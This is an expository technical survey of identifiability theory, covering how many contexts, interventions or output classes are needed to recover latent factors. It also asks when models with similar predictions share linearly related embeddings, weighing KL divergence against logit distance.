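Fewer contexts can also be enough when the goal is to recover less about the factors. Li, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, divide the n factors into m that change between domains and n − m that do not. In a collection of photographs, sketches and infographics, the style of an image changes with the domain, but the meaning of "teapot" stays the same. They prove that m + 1 domains are enough to separate the changing group from the rest.

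The reason is that one differentiation now does the work of two. Take the difference in log-density between a domain and the baseline, and differentiate it with respect to a learned coordinate c that is supposed to be invariant. The learned model's side is zero, because c has the same distribution in every domain. The true side gives

Σᵢ [qᵢ′(sᵢ, u) − qᵢ′(sᵢ, u₀)] ∂sᵢ/∂c = 0,

where the sum covers the m changing factors. There are m unknowns, the derivatives ∂sᵢ/∂c, and no second derivatives of the log-densities. With m independent equations every unknown is zero, so no changing factor depends on an invariant coordinate. Even Gaussian factors that change only in their means can satisfy this condition, although no number of such contexts separates them from one another.

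Li and colleagues overstate their result when they describe it as equivalent to recovering the individual factors, because it still allows any invertible mixture of the factors within the group that changes. If all ten factors change, the formula gives 11 domains, but the group is then the whole space and the theorem establishes nothing. The theorem is useful when few factors change. Separating out the invariant group requires a further assumption about how the distributions vary.

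In the extension to labelled data, each combination of domain and class label counts as a context. If ten factors depend on the domain, the label or both, the theorem requires 11 suitable combinations. Three domains with four classes provide 12 combinations.

### Interventions on causally linked factors

Factors that influence one another are usually not independent within a context, so the theorems above do not apply to them. Causal representation learning describes such factors with a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each factor to those it directly affects. Most theorems in this area assume a separate intervention on every factor. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) note in *Beyond identifiability* that if each intervention targets a single factor, the number of interventions needed grows in proportion to n.

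Far fewer interventions can be enough when each one targets several factors. Lee and colleagues assume that the mixing and the causal links are linear and that an intervention removes all variation from the factors it targets. The targets can be unknown, but for any two factors, some intervention must target the first and not the second, and another must do the reverse. Each factor is then targeted by a different set of interventions. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of interventions, so about log n interventions are enough for n factors. No method could improve on that order of growth, even if it observed the factors directly and knew the targets.

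Five interventions are enough for ten factors, because there are ten ways to choose two interventions out of five and each factor can have its own pair. Suppose interventions 1 and 2 target factor A. A is then the only factor that varies under all of interventions 3, 4 and 5, because every other pair includes at least one of those three. Under each intervention, the observations vary only along the mixing-matrix columns of the six untouched factors. The sets of directions for interventions 3, 4 and 5 share a single line, which is the column for A. Four interventions would be too few, since they allow at most six factors to be separated this way.

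The theorem also requires data without any intervention, and recovering the causal graph takes two versions of these data with different noise levels. If every distribution counts as a context, ten factors need at least seven contexts. The number is this low only if the interventions are strong. A drug that only weakened four factors would leave all ten directions in the data, and the intersection argument would fail.

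### Why a causal graph takes only three environments

Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, considers a different problem, where the causal variables are observed and only the arrows between them are unknown. The hidden quantities are the noise terms, one per variable, and each environment rescales them. Montagna proves that if the noise is Gaussian and the causal links form an invertible function, a base environment and two others are enough to identify the graph, however many variables it has.

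The proof is close to the calculation with two covariance matrices. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the noise terms with respect to the observed variables, at the point where every noise term equals its mean. At that point the slope of a Gaussian log-density is zero, which eliminates the awkward terms that come from the curvature of the causal links. The difference in the second derivatives of the log-density between the base environment and environment e is then

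Hₑ = JᵀΩₑJ,

where Ωₑ is diagonal. Two such matrices give H₁⁻¹H₂ = J⁻¹(Ω₁⁻¹Ω₂)J, and the eigenvectors of this product are the columns of J⁻¹. The linear example needed one context fewer because the determinant of a linear map is constant, which leaves nothing for a base environment to cancel.

The graph depends only on which entries of J are zero, and one typical point is enough to find them. Nonlinear ICA, by contrast, has to recover the factors at every point. The graph result also requires each environment to rescale every noise term, and the ratios of the resulting changes must differ from variable to variable. The result for three contexts is therefore not evidence that three could determine a hidden representation.

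### Why dependent factors can require hundreds

The most contexts are needed when a method assumes neither independent factors nor interventions. In *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026) allow any correlations among the factors, but assume linear mixing and domains that differ only in the scale of each factor. In brain recordings, for example, the same networks might be active in every person but at different strengths.

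Rescaling factors can change only the sign of their correlations, so if an alternative set of factors explains the data, the squared correlation between any two of them must be the same in every domain. A squared correlation is a squared covariance divided by two variances. The covariance and the variances are each sums of products of two scales, so clearing the fraction gives an equation whose terms are products of four scales. For two factors there are five such products: d₁⁴, d₁³d₂, d₁²d₂², d₁d₂³ and d₂⁴. For n factors there are "n + 3 choose 4", which is 715 when n = 10. With that many independent domains, every coefficient in the equation must be zero, and the alternative factors are then the true ones, reordered and rescaled.

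Xu and colleagues call this number sufficient but not necessary, and their simulations support this. With ten factors and 5,000 samples per domain, the average correlation between the true and recovered factors was 0.998 with 10 domains, 0.999 with 20 and 0.991 with 30. Comparing the number of measured covariances with the number of unknown parameters shows that at least three domains are necessary. So for typical scales, the number of domains needed is between 3 and about 10, far below 715.

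They also applied the method to brain scans of 565 people, treating each person as a domain and looking for five factors. The formula requires 70 domains for five factors, so the number of people was more than sufficient. Some of the recovered factors had correlations with each other as high as 0.96, which a method that assumes uncorrelated factors would have missed. When they refitted the model to 20 resampled versions of the data, the factors had an average correlation of 0.88 with those from the full data. This is fairly stable, but well short of the exact agreement in the theorem.

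### Many contexts, few directions

All these formulas count only independent changes. With three factors and one statistic each, the theorem requires a baseline and three independent changes. Suppose six contexts besides the baseline change the λ values as follows.

| Context | Change in λ₁ | Change in λ₂ | Change in λ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
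| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The third column is always the sum of the other two, so the matrix has rank 2. Every difference between contexts has the form

a·q(s₁) + b·q(s₂) + (a + b)·q(s₃) = a·[q(s₁) + q(s₃)] + b·[q(s₂) + q(s₃)].

A network that learned only the two sums in square brackets could distinguish the contexts perfectly. It would not have to learn the third factor's statistic separately, even if a thousand more contexts with the same pattern were added. Adding one context that changes only λ₃ would raise the rank to 3, which meets the theorem's condition.

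Rathod, Belsare and colleagues (2026) apply similar arithmetic to Montagna's setting in *Sample Complexity of Causal Identification with Temporal Heterogeneity*. If the environments at any one time step supply only r of the n necessary directions, the data must cover at least n/r time steps, rounded up. Ten variables with three directions per step therefore require four steps, provided each step adds as many new directions as possible. The paper presents this bound as a limit on every method based on variances and covariances. That seems too strong for linear mixing, because the mixing matrix was identifiable in the earlier example with two covariance matrices, even though only one of the two variances changed. The bound fits methods that use only the differences between environments.

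Near copies of a context are harder to recognise as a problem than exact copies. Suppose two contexts change the λ values of two factors by (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The matrix of these changes has rank 2, so the theorem applies. But its smallest singular value, the smallest factor by which it stretches any vector, is only about 0.007, compared with 1 for changes of (1, 0) and (0, 1). With a finite sample, such a small singular value matters for the same reason that variance ratios close to 1 did in the linear case.

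### Samples and the strength of variation

Lyu and Fu put the smallest singular value into an error bound for nonlinear ICA in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. They measure error by the mixed second derivatives ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ from the proof of the 2n + 1 theorem, which are all zero when the method has separated the factors. If the network can represent the ideal solution exactly, the bound on the root-mean-square error shrinks as

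N^(−1/8) / σ,

where N is the total number of samples and σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix in the Assumption of Variability, for the best choice of contexts. Halving the bound takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many samples, and so does making up for a σ half as large. Taken literally, a fall in σ from 1 to 0.007 would call for more than 10¹⁷ times as many. That is an upper bound on the error, and probably a very loose one, so its use is to show which quantities matter. A network that is too small adds an error that more data cannot remove.

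The experiments in the same work used two factors and five time segments. With both 5,000 and 10,000 total samples, recovery improved as the network's layers grew from 4 to 64 neurons, then declined as they grew further. This fits the part of the theory in which a larger network can come closer to the ideal solution but needs more data. The experiments did not vary σ, so they did not test the predicted effect of weak variation.

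For their linear model with several targets per intervention, Lee and colleagues obtain a much faster rate. The typical error in a column of the mixing matrix is at most of order √(r log(pN)/N), where p is the number of observed variables, N is the number of samples, and r is the largest number of factors that still vary in any environment. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of samples halves this bound. Its constant factor grows when the variation along some direction is weak compared with the strongest, so near-degenerate data again require more samples for the same guarantee.

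Xu and colleagues varied the number of samples per context in simulations. With ten factors and 20 contexts, the average correlation with the true factors rose from 0.900 at 200 samples per context to 0.988 at 1,000 and 0.999 at 5,000. A standard method stayed at 0.823 throughout because it wrongly assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, which extra samples cannot correct.

The shape of the distributions also affects how many samples are needed. Rathod and colleagues calculate that estimating variances takes 1 + 3/(ν − 4) times as many samples from Student's t data, in which extreme values are more common, as from Gaussian data. The parameter ν must exceed 4, and a smaller ν makes extreme values more common. The factor is 1.5 for ν = 10 and 4 for ν = 5.

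*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) proposes a simpler rule, in which the number of samples needed is proportional to n/(ε²Δ). Here ε is one minus the average correlation between learned and true factors, and Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between any two contexts. This rule cannot hold in general, because Δ measures only how much pairs of contexts differ, not whether their effects are independent. For example, if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change between contexts, Δ can be arbitrarily large, but no number of samples would resolve the rotation.

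The rule predicts that the error falls as N^(−1/2), but in the most favourable of Jiang's 15 training set-ups the fitted exponent was −0.0014, so 20 times as much data made almost no difference. The results are also inconsistent. In one experiment, 5,000 samples were enough for an error of 0.10 with ten factors and Δ = 1, while in another the same settings gave errors between 0.53 and 0.65. Jiang attributes the nearly constant error to imperfect optimisation, which may be part of the explanation, but the rule still lacks support as a guide to sample size.

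### Web-scale data

Nobody can evaluate these formulas for the text and images that large models learn from, because nobody has counted the hidden factors or the contexts. Authors, websites, languages, dates and subjects are plausible contexts for a web page. But many pages copy one another or follow the same template, and the number of independent directions among them is unknown.

Guessing the number of factors does not tell us whether a corpus has enough contexts either. If text had a million hidden factors, the 2n + 1 theorem would require about two million contexts, which a corpus of billions of pages might well contain. The formula for dependent factors would require about 4 × 10²², more than any corpus could contain. Text probably violates assumptions of both theorems, since its factors are unlikely to be conditionally independent or to mix linearly. Both conditions are also only sufficient,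 so having fewer contexts than either number would not show that the representation is ambiguous.

Only the qualitative point carries over. If the contexts vary only weakly in some direction, the corresponding factors are hard to recover from a finite sample, even when there are many contexts. For classifiers and language models, the relevant count may instead be the number of possible outputs, such as next tokens.

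## Why classifiers and language models can be fixed up to a linear map

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that two trained classifiers or language models have the same embeddings up to an invertible linear map if they make the same predictions and have enough sufficiently different outputs. This theorem is simpler than those of nonlinear ICA, which give conditions under which a network recovers hidden factors. It assumes no hidden factors and compares the two models only with each other, so it concerns statistical rather than structural identifiability.

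### Models that end in a softmax

The theorem covers every model that applies a softmax to the scores f(x)·g(y), so that p(y | x) is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). The embedding f(x) and the unembedding g(y) each have M coordinates, where M is the width of the representation. Image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2 and BERT, which fills in masked words.

Some contrastive learners also have this form. They learn from unlabelled data by picking the true partner of an input from a set of candidates. In contrastive predictive coding, for instance, x is one part of an image, the candidates are patches from the same image and from others, and g is a second neural network. The softmax runs over the current candidates instead of a fixed list of answers.

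Many classifiers also add a constant, the bias, to each score. The conclusion still holds, except that the linear map may then come with a shift.

### From equal predictions to a linear map

Let (f, g) and (f′, g′) be two models of width M that give every answer the same probability for an input x. For any two answers a and b, the ratios of the probabilities are then equal as well:

p(a | x) / p(b | x) = p′(a | x) / p′(b | x).

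Within each model the two probabilities have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels. Taking logarithms leaves an equation between log-odds:

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

Now choose M pairs of answers. Let L be the matrix whose M columns are the differences g(a) − g(b), and let L′ be the matrix for the same pairs in the other model. Together the M equations read

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).

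If the differences are linearly independent in both models, both matrices are invertible, and

f′(x) = Af(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

A contains only unembeddings, so the same matrix relates the two models' embeddings for every input on which their predictions agree. A linear relation for a single input would mean little, since some matrix can turn almost any vector into any other. If the embeddings span the whole space, the unembeddings also match, up to a corresponding linear map and a common shift. The shift remains because adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't change any probability.

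The steps resemble the proof for time-contrastive learning, where subtracting one segment's equation from the others removed the unknown mixing function. This proof has no mixing function to remove, so it doesn't require independent factors or an invertible relation between factors and data.

The linear relation is guaranteed only for inputs on which the two models make equal predictions. Suppose two classifiers assign the same probabilities for every photograph of an animal but not for every X-ray. Then f′(x) = Af(x) for every photograph. The equation fails for any X-ray on which the classifiers' log-odds for the chosen pairs differ, because it would make those log-odds equal. Equal accuracy is not enough to guarantee the relation, since the equations also involve the log-odds between answers to which both models assign low probability.

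With unlimited data, perfect training and enough capacity, both models would reproduce the true probabilities, so their predictions would agree on all inputs from the data distribution. Nelson and colleagues argue that the predictions would also agree if the models could not represent the true probabilities exactly, as long as there is a unique best approximation. If the unembeddings are fixed, the best approximation is unique, provided every answer has a positive probability. But each training run learns its own unembeddings, so this argument does not rule out two equally good approximations that make different predictions.

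The condition that every probability is positive is also doubtful for text. Nelson and colleagues treat it as trivially true if any token might come next. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) object that some sequences never occur in real text, whereas a softmax gives every sequence a positive probability. Training could then lower the score of an impossible token forever without reaching an optimum. The same would happen to the scores of the other labels for a photograph that could only be of a dog.

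### Two coordinates need three outputs

When M = 2 and three outputs have unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), their scores are 0, f₁ and f₂. So f₁ and f₂ are the log-odds of the second and third outputs against the first. If the model gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, its embedding must be (ln 1.5, ln 2.5), or about (0.41, 0.92).

Another training run might end with the unembeddings (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). To make the same predictions, it needs 2f′₁ = f₁ and f′₁ + f′₂ = f₂, which gives

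f′₁ = f₁/2 and f′₂ = f₂ − f₁/2.

Its embedding of the same input is about (0.20, 0.71). The two embeddings differ, but the same linear formula relates them for every input.

If the model has only the outputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), the probabilities depend on f₁ alone. The other coordinate could be the brightness of the image, the square of the brightness or random noise, and the predictions would be the same. A third output at (2, 0) would not change this, because its differences from the other two also lie along the first axis.

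M independent differences require at least M + 1 outputs. Time-contrastive learning therefore needs n + 1 segments, because its classifier has one output per segment. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 769 it needs. Image classifiers can have too few classes. ResNet-50, a standard design, has 2,048 coordinates, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes provide at most 999 independent differences. The same 1,000 classes are enough for ViT-B/16, an image model with 768 coordinates.

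Even with enough outputs, the differences may not be independent. Roeder and colleagues consider independence a mild assumption because random initial weights violate it with probability zero. This argument rules out exact dependence but not near-dependence, which matters when the models' predictions are only approximately equal.

### Early tests

Roeder and colleagues began with a simulation that satisfied every assumption. They drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution and divided them into 18 classes by direction. They trained a small network with a two-dimensional embedding on these classes and used its predictions as the true labels, so that another network of the same design could match them exactly. They then trained two new networks from different random starts, and the mean CCA between the two networks' embeddings reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

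The next test used contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Given a patch from the top half of an image, the model had to pick the matching patch from the bottom half, using an embedding of 64 coordinates. The linear similarity between separately trained models increased during training, with the number of training images, and with the width of the hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 neurons.

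For language, Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare four published GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were more similar across models than three earlier layers were. Before applying CCA, they reduced each representation to its 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions of largest variance, because small noisy directions can produce spuriously high correlations. But stretching a representation changes which directions have the largest variance, so two representations that differ only by a linear map could score below 1.

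These results are consistent with the theorem, but they are weak evidence for the role of diversity. None of the tests varied the number of outputs or compared models above and below the threshold of M + 1. The experiment with more images varied the sample size within one collection. The GPT-2 models had different widths and made different predictions, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. Their last layers might also be the most similar because those layers are closest to a shared target.

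The theorem does not cover earlier layers, because they affect the scores nonlinearly. Nelson and colleagues prove that such layers agree approximately, up to rotations, reflections and shifts, if two models have equal outputs and their remaining layers barely distort distances. Suppose those layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The error is then at most

c√(2L + L²) × (diameter of the representation),

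where c depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so the bound is smaller than the diameter itself only if L is below about 0.0014. Real layers almost certainly distort distances by more than 0.14%. The similarity that researchers measure between inner layers therefore needs another explanation, or a much tighter bound.

### What stays fixed when outputs are too few

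Marconato and colleagues work out exactly what two models with equal predictions still have in common when the diversity condition fails, even if the models have different widths.

The idea is that some parts of a representation have no effect on predictions. If a component of the embedding is perpendicular to every difference of unembeddings, it contributes nothing to any log-odds. The same holds for a component of the unembeddings that is perpendicular to every embedding. The number of dimensions that remain after removing both is the model's effective complexity. If F is the space that the embeddings span, and G is the space that the differences of unembeddings span, it equals

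dim F − dim(F ∩ G⊥),

where G⊥ contains the directions perpendicular to G. For example, suppose a model has three coordinates, its embeddings vary only in coordinates 1 and 2, and its unembeddings vary only in coordinates 1 and 3. Then F has two dimensions, one of which is perpendicular to G, so the effective complexity is 1.

Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions if and only if they have the same effective complexity and matching invertible linear maps relate the parts that affect predictions. The other parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. When the embeddings and the differences of unembeddings both span the full width, every part affects predictions. For models of equal width, the result then reduces to the theorem of Roeder and colleagues.

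In a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, at most 999 of the 2,048 dimensions affect the predictions. The theorem does not constrain the other 1,049 or more, so a low CCA over the full embedding would not be evidence against it. In the GPT-2 comparison, if each of the four models satisfies the diversity condition, its effective complexity equals its width, so two models of different widths cannot make exactly the same predictions.

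The title *All or None* refers to linear patterns that researchers often find in language models. For example, the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the space that affects predictions, the two differences are parallel exactly when

log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

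for every input x, with the same nonzero number β. The equation involves only probabilities. So if the pattern holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same predictions, and if it fails in one, it fails in all. Marconato and colleagues prove a similar result, under further conditions, for linear readouts that answer a question about a text, such as whether it is in English.

Researchers often see parallel lines in plots of the full representation, even though the theorem allows large distortions in the parts that do not affect predictions. These distortions must be small in practice. Marconato and colleagues point out this puzzle and suggest that developers may happen to choose widths for which the diversity condition holds, or that the architecture and training algorithm favour undistorted solutions. In the second case, equal predictions alone would not explain the agreement.

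### What varied data contributes

The condition depends on the model as well as the data, because the unembeddings are part of the model. Nelson and colleagues show that the differences of unembeddings span the space exactly when the unembeddings of answers drawn from the data vary in every direction. Almost any data set with at least M + 1 different answers allows this, so they conclude that the condition is "best regarded as a condition on the model". A narrow corpus and a broad one could both satisfy it, and the theorem would then guarantee agreement for both.

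The data must still contain enough different tokens, because tokens that never occur do not count. A corpus with only 500 different tokens could not satisfy the condition for the smallest GPT-2, however large the official vocabulary. Ordinary text easily contains enough.

Varied data matter more through their effect on the embeddings. Suppose a model's embeddings have two coordinates and there are three possible answers. Let t be the log-odds of the second answer against the first, and suppose that in a narrow data set the log-odds of the third against the first always equal 2t. Both of the following models then make perfect predictions.

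| | Unembeddings | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (t, 2t) |
| Model B | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) | (t, anything) |

If "anything" is the square of t, for example, no linear map turns model A's embedding into model B's. If we add inputs for which the two log-odds vary independently, model B cannot fit them, because its unembeddings always make one log-odds twice the other. Any width-2 model that fits them must have embeddings and unembeddings that span both dimensions, so all such models agree up to a linear map.

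The general version uses a table of true log-odds, with one row per input and one column per answer, each compared with the same baseline answer. The rank of this table is the effective complexity of every model that reproduces the true probabilities. This rank depends only on the data and is the closest counterpart here to the number of independent contexts in nonlinear ICA. If the rank equals M, every perfect model of width M must satisfy the diversity condition. If the rank is lower, models such as B are also possible.

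Such models are probably unusual, because unembeddings like model B's are unlikely according to Roeder and colleagues' argument about random initial weights. Two ordinary training runs on the narrow data would then both produce models like model A, whose embeddings would agree up to a linear map but contain only t. So narrow data can be enough for agreement. Varied data make the shared representation richer and extend it to more kinds of input, since the linear relation holds only where the models' predictions agree.

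### From agreement to the true factors

Two models can agree perfectly without representing the factors that generated the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, add assumptions under which a classifier does recover these factors up to a linear map. (Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers.)

They assume that the hidden factors form a vector z of length 1 with d coordinates, and that each class c has a centre v_c on the same sphere. Items of a class cluster around its centre with density

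p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z),

known as a von Mises–Fisher distribution. It resembles a Gaussian on the sphere, and a larger κ means tighter clusters. Different factors must always produce different observations, and the centres must be numerous and spread out enough.

The linear theorem makes it easy to see why these assumptions are enough. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns the density into

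p(c | z) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z).

This is a softmax model with embedding κz and unembeddings v_c. A perfect classifier makes the same predictions as this true model, so if its width is d, its embedding must be a linear map of z. The labels must follow the clusters, but their meaning does not matter. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for a method that treats every training image as its own class. However, if all the centres lay in one plane, the classifier would not have to recover the directions outside it.

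The simulations measured how much of the variance in the true factors a linear function of the embedding could explain. They used 1,000 samples and changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 5 coordinates, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| 1,000 classes | 99.8% |
| 10 coordinates | 97.2% |
| 20 coordinates | 82.1% |
| κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| Gaussian clusters | 99.6% |
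| Laplace clusters | 85.4% |

Five coordinates require at least six classes, so even ten are enough in theory, and adding more made little difference. With 20 coordinates, 100 classes are also more than enough, yet recovery was much worse, probably because the sample was limited. The result for κ = 50 may be poor because the clusters hardly overlap. An item's label is then almost certain, so it contains little information about where the item lies within its cluster.

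The tests on images are harder to interpret. Reizinger and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 512 coordinates to classify the objects in simple computer-generated pictures, then fitted linear readouts for properties that were not labels. On the dSprites collection, the readout of horizontal position had a correlation of 0.99 with the true position, compared with 0.92 for a readout from the raw pixels. On Shapes3D, the correlation for object size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 from pixels. The theorem cannot explain the dSprites result, because dSprites has only three shapes, so the predictions constrain at most two dimensions of the embedding, and an object's position is unrelated to its shape. The network kept this information for some other reason, probably its architecture.

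Reizinger and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, using properties that human annotators had marked, such as texture and shape. Linear readouts from the embeddings predicted most of these properties better than chance. However, some properties, such as brightness, could also be predicted from the raw pixels or from untrained networks, and the researchers acknowledge that the annotated properties are probably not the true factors.

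For language models, factors on a sphere are a poor description of text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, instead assume discrete hidden concepts, such as topic or tone, which generate both the input and the next token. The concepts can influence one another in any way, and different combinations can produce the same text. Under their assumptions, the embedding is approximately

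f(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithm of the probability of every combination of concepts, given the input. If the concepts are language (English or French) and tone (friendly or hostile), ℓ(x) has four entries. The embedding thus reflects how probable each combination is, which a reader of the input may not be able to settle.

Besides the diversity condition, the result requires the input and the next token together to almost determine the concepts. It also requires the probabilities of the concepts to differ only slightly between the tokens that the proof compares. Small differences keep the error small, but they also shrink the term that contains the concepts, because the matrix A is built from the same differences. The approximation is informative only if that term shrinks more slowly than the error.

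The linear map may also lose information. Twenty binary concepts have 1,048,576 possible combinations, while an embedding in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates. A matrix that reduces a million numbers to 768 has no inverse, so inputs with different concept probabilities could have the same embedding. Two language models could then match up to an invertible linear map even though neither model's embedding is enough to recover the concept probabilities.

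## When two models predict almost alike but represent differently

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues guarantees that two models have the same embeddings, up to an invertible linear map, if they make exactly the same predictions. In practice, two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Whether nearly equal predictions guarantee nearly matching embeddings depends on how one measures the difference between predictions.

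The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an input x it equals

KL = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)],

with the sum over all answers y. The divergence between two models is the average over inputs. Ordinary training lowers this quantity, because the cross-entropy loss is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, plus a constant that depends only on the data. But each log-ratio counts in proportion to p(y | x), so even a large disagreement about a very unlikely answer adds almost nothing. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, use this weakness to construct pairs of models whose KL divergence is as small as one likes, although no linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's.

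### The same clusters in a different order

A small version of their construction has four classes and two coordinates. In each model, all pictures of a class have the same embedding, and the class's unembedding points in the same direction as that embedding but has length R.

| Class | Embedding in model 1 | Embedding in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
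| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Dog | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

In model 2, the unembeddings of truck and dog have switched places, and the clusters of embeddings have moved with them. In both models, the correct class gets a score of R, the two neighbouring classes get 0 and the opposite class gets −R, so the models give the correct class the same probability. They differ only in which wrong class is least likely. For a picture of a cat, it is truck in model 1 and dog in model 2.

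As R grows, both models assign more probability to the correct class, and the wrong classes contribute less to the KL divergence. The divergence is R(1 − e^(−R)) / (e^R + 2 + e^(−R)), which goes to zero, while the embeddings do not change.

| Length R | KL divergence | Summed squared difference in scores | Mean CCA of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 200 | 0.5 |
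| 20 | 0.00000004 | 800 | 0.5 |

No linear map relates the embeddings, because a linear map sends opposite points to opposite points, and cat and truck are opposite in model 1 but not in model 2. The mean CCA is 0.5 because the sum of the two coordinates agrees perfectly between the models, while the difference between the coordinates is uncorrelated.

The general proof holds for any width of at least two, provided there are more classes than coordinates. Nielsen and colleagues also computed an example in which they spaced the unembeddings evenly around a circle and permuted them. When they increased the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the mean CCA never rose above 0.001. If every input has a single correct label, the training loss of both models also goes to zero, so two models can have nearly perfect loss and still have unrelated representations.

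The construction requires nearly certain predictions. Suppose the data also contain blurred photographs that could equally be a car or a truck. Model 1 can place them halfway between its car and truck clusters. In model 2, car and truck have opposite unembeddings, so their scores are equal only if both are zero, and then cat or dog scores at least as high. Car and truck together therefore get at most half the probability, and the KL divergence for these photographs stays near log 2, or 0.69, however long the unembeddings are. If one photograph in ten is like this, the average divergence cannot fall much below 0.07. Ambiguous inputs thus constrain the representation in a way that clear-cut inputs do not.

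### Trained classifiers

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They gave the embeddings only two coordinates so they could plot them. The automobile and truck clusters were neighbours in all ten networks, as were the cat and dog clusters. The airplane and bird clusters were neighbours in only five. The researchers suggest that separating very similar classes would hurt performance, whereas other classes have several equally good positions.

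In one of the networks, the truck cluster lay between automobile and ship, and in another it lay between automobile and horse. These two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA was only 0.55. This is evidence that equally good models can represent images differently. However, the two networks' predictions were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1 in either direction.

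The narrow embedding probably also exaggerates the effect. In two dimensions, ten clusters tend to spread out around a circle, where each has two neighbours. In nine or more dimensions, all ten centres could be equally far from one another, and a linear map could then produce any permutation of them. Language models have far more tokens than coordinates, so they cannot avoid the problem this way.

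A second experiment varied the size of the network. The inputs were 20,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, and each point's label depended on its direction, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. For each number of classes, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, and kept those that were more than 90% accurate. Wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar embeddings, and both similarities varied less from pair to pair. The data were equally varied at every width, so this improvement is due to the network. Part of it may come from better fits, since the narrow networks often missed the accuracy threshold. With 18 classes, only 10 of the 20 networks of width 64 passed, compared with 19 at width 256.

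A new distance, based on log-probabilities each divided by how much it varies, measures the difference in predictions. A distance of ε guarantees that the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale where 0 means a match, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates. In the constructed example, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence shrank toward zero. But the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two coordinates and about 0.00065 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the distance was about 1.55.

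### Comparing scores instead of probabilities

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a simpler distance with a more useful guarantee. Let u(x) be the list of a model's scores for the input x, also called logits, shifted so that they add up to zero. The shift does not change any probability, and it makes the logits depend on the probabilities alone. The logit distance d between two models is given by

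d² = average over x of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖².

Here every answer has equal weight, however unlikely. In the four-class example, d² is 2R² (the third column of the second table), so it grows as R increases, while the KL divergence shrinks.

For two models of width M, the theorem is

mean CCA(f, f′) ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ is the M-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of u(x) across inputs, for one of the two models. Logits are a linear function of the embedding, so this matrix has at most M nonzero eigenvalues. If there are M of them, μ is the smallest. It is the variance of the logits in the direction in which they vary least. The same bound holds for the unembeddings.

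The bound depends on μ because the second model must reproduce the first model's logits from its own embedding. If some direction of the first embedding has no linear counterpart in the second, the second model misses the variation of the logits along it, which adds to the distance. The proof makes this precise with the inequality

(1 − ρ₁²)μ₁ + … + (1 − ρ_M²)μ_M ≤ d²,

where the ρᵢ are the canonical correlations and the μᵢ are the eigenvalues, both in decreasing order. Replacing each μᵢ by the smallest one, and each ρᵢ² by the larger number ρᵢ, gives the theorem.

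In the four-class example, both eigenvalues equal R², so the bound is 1 − 2R²/(2R²) = 0 for every R. The bound is loose, since the true mean CCA is 0.5, but longer unembeddings cannot make the two models look more similar than they are.

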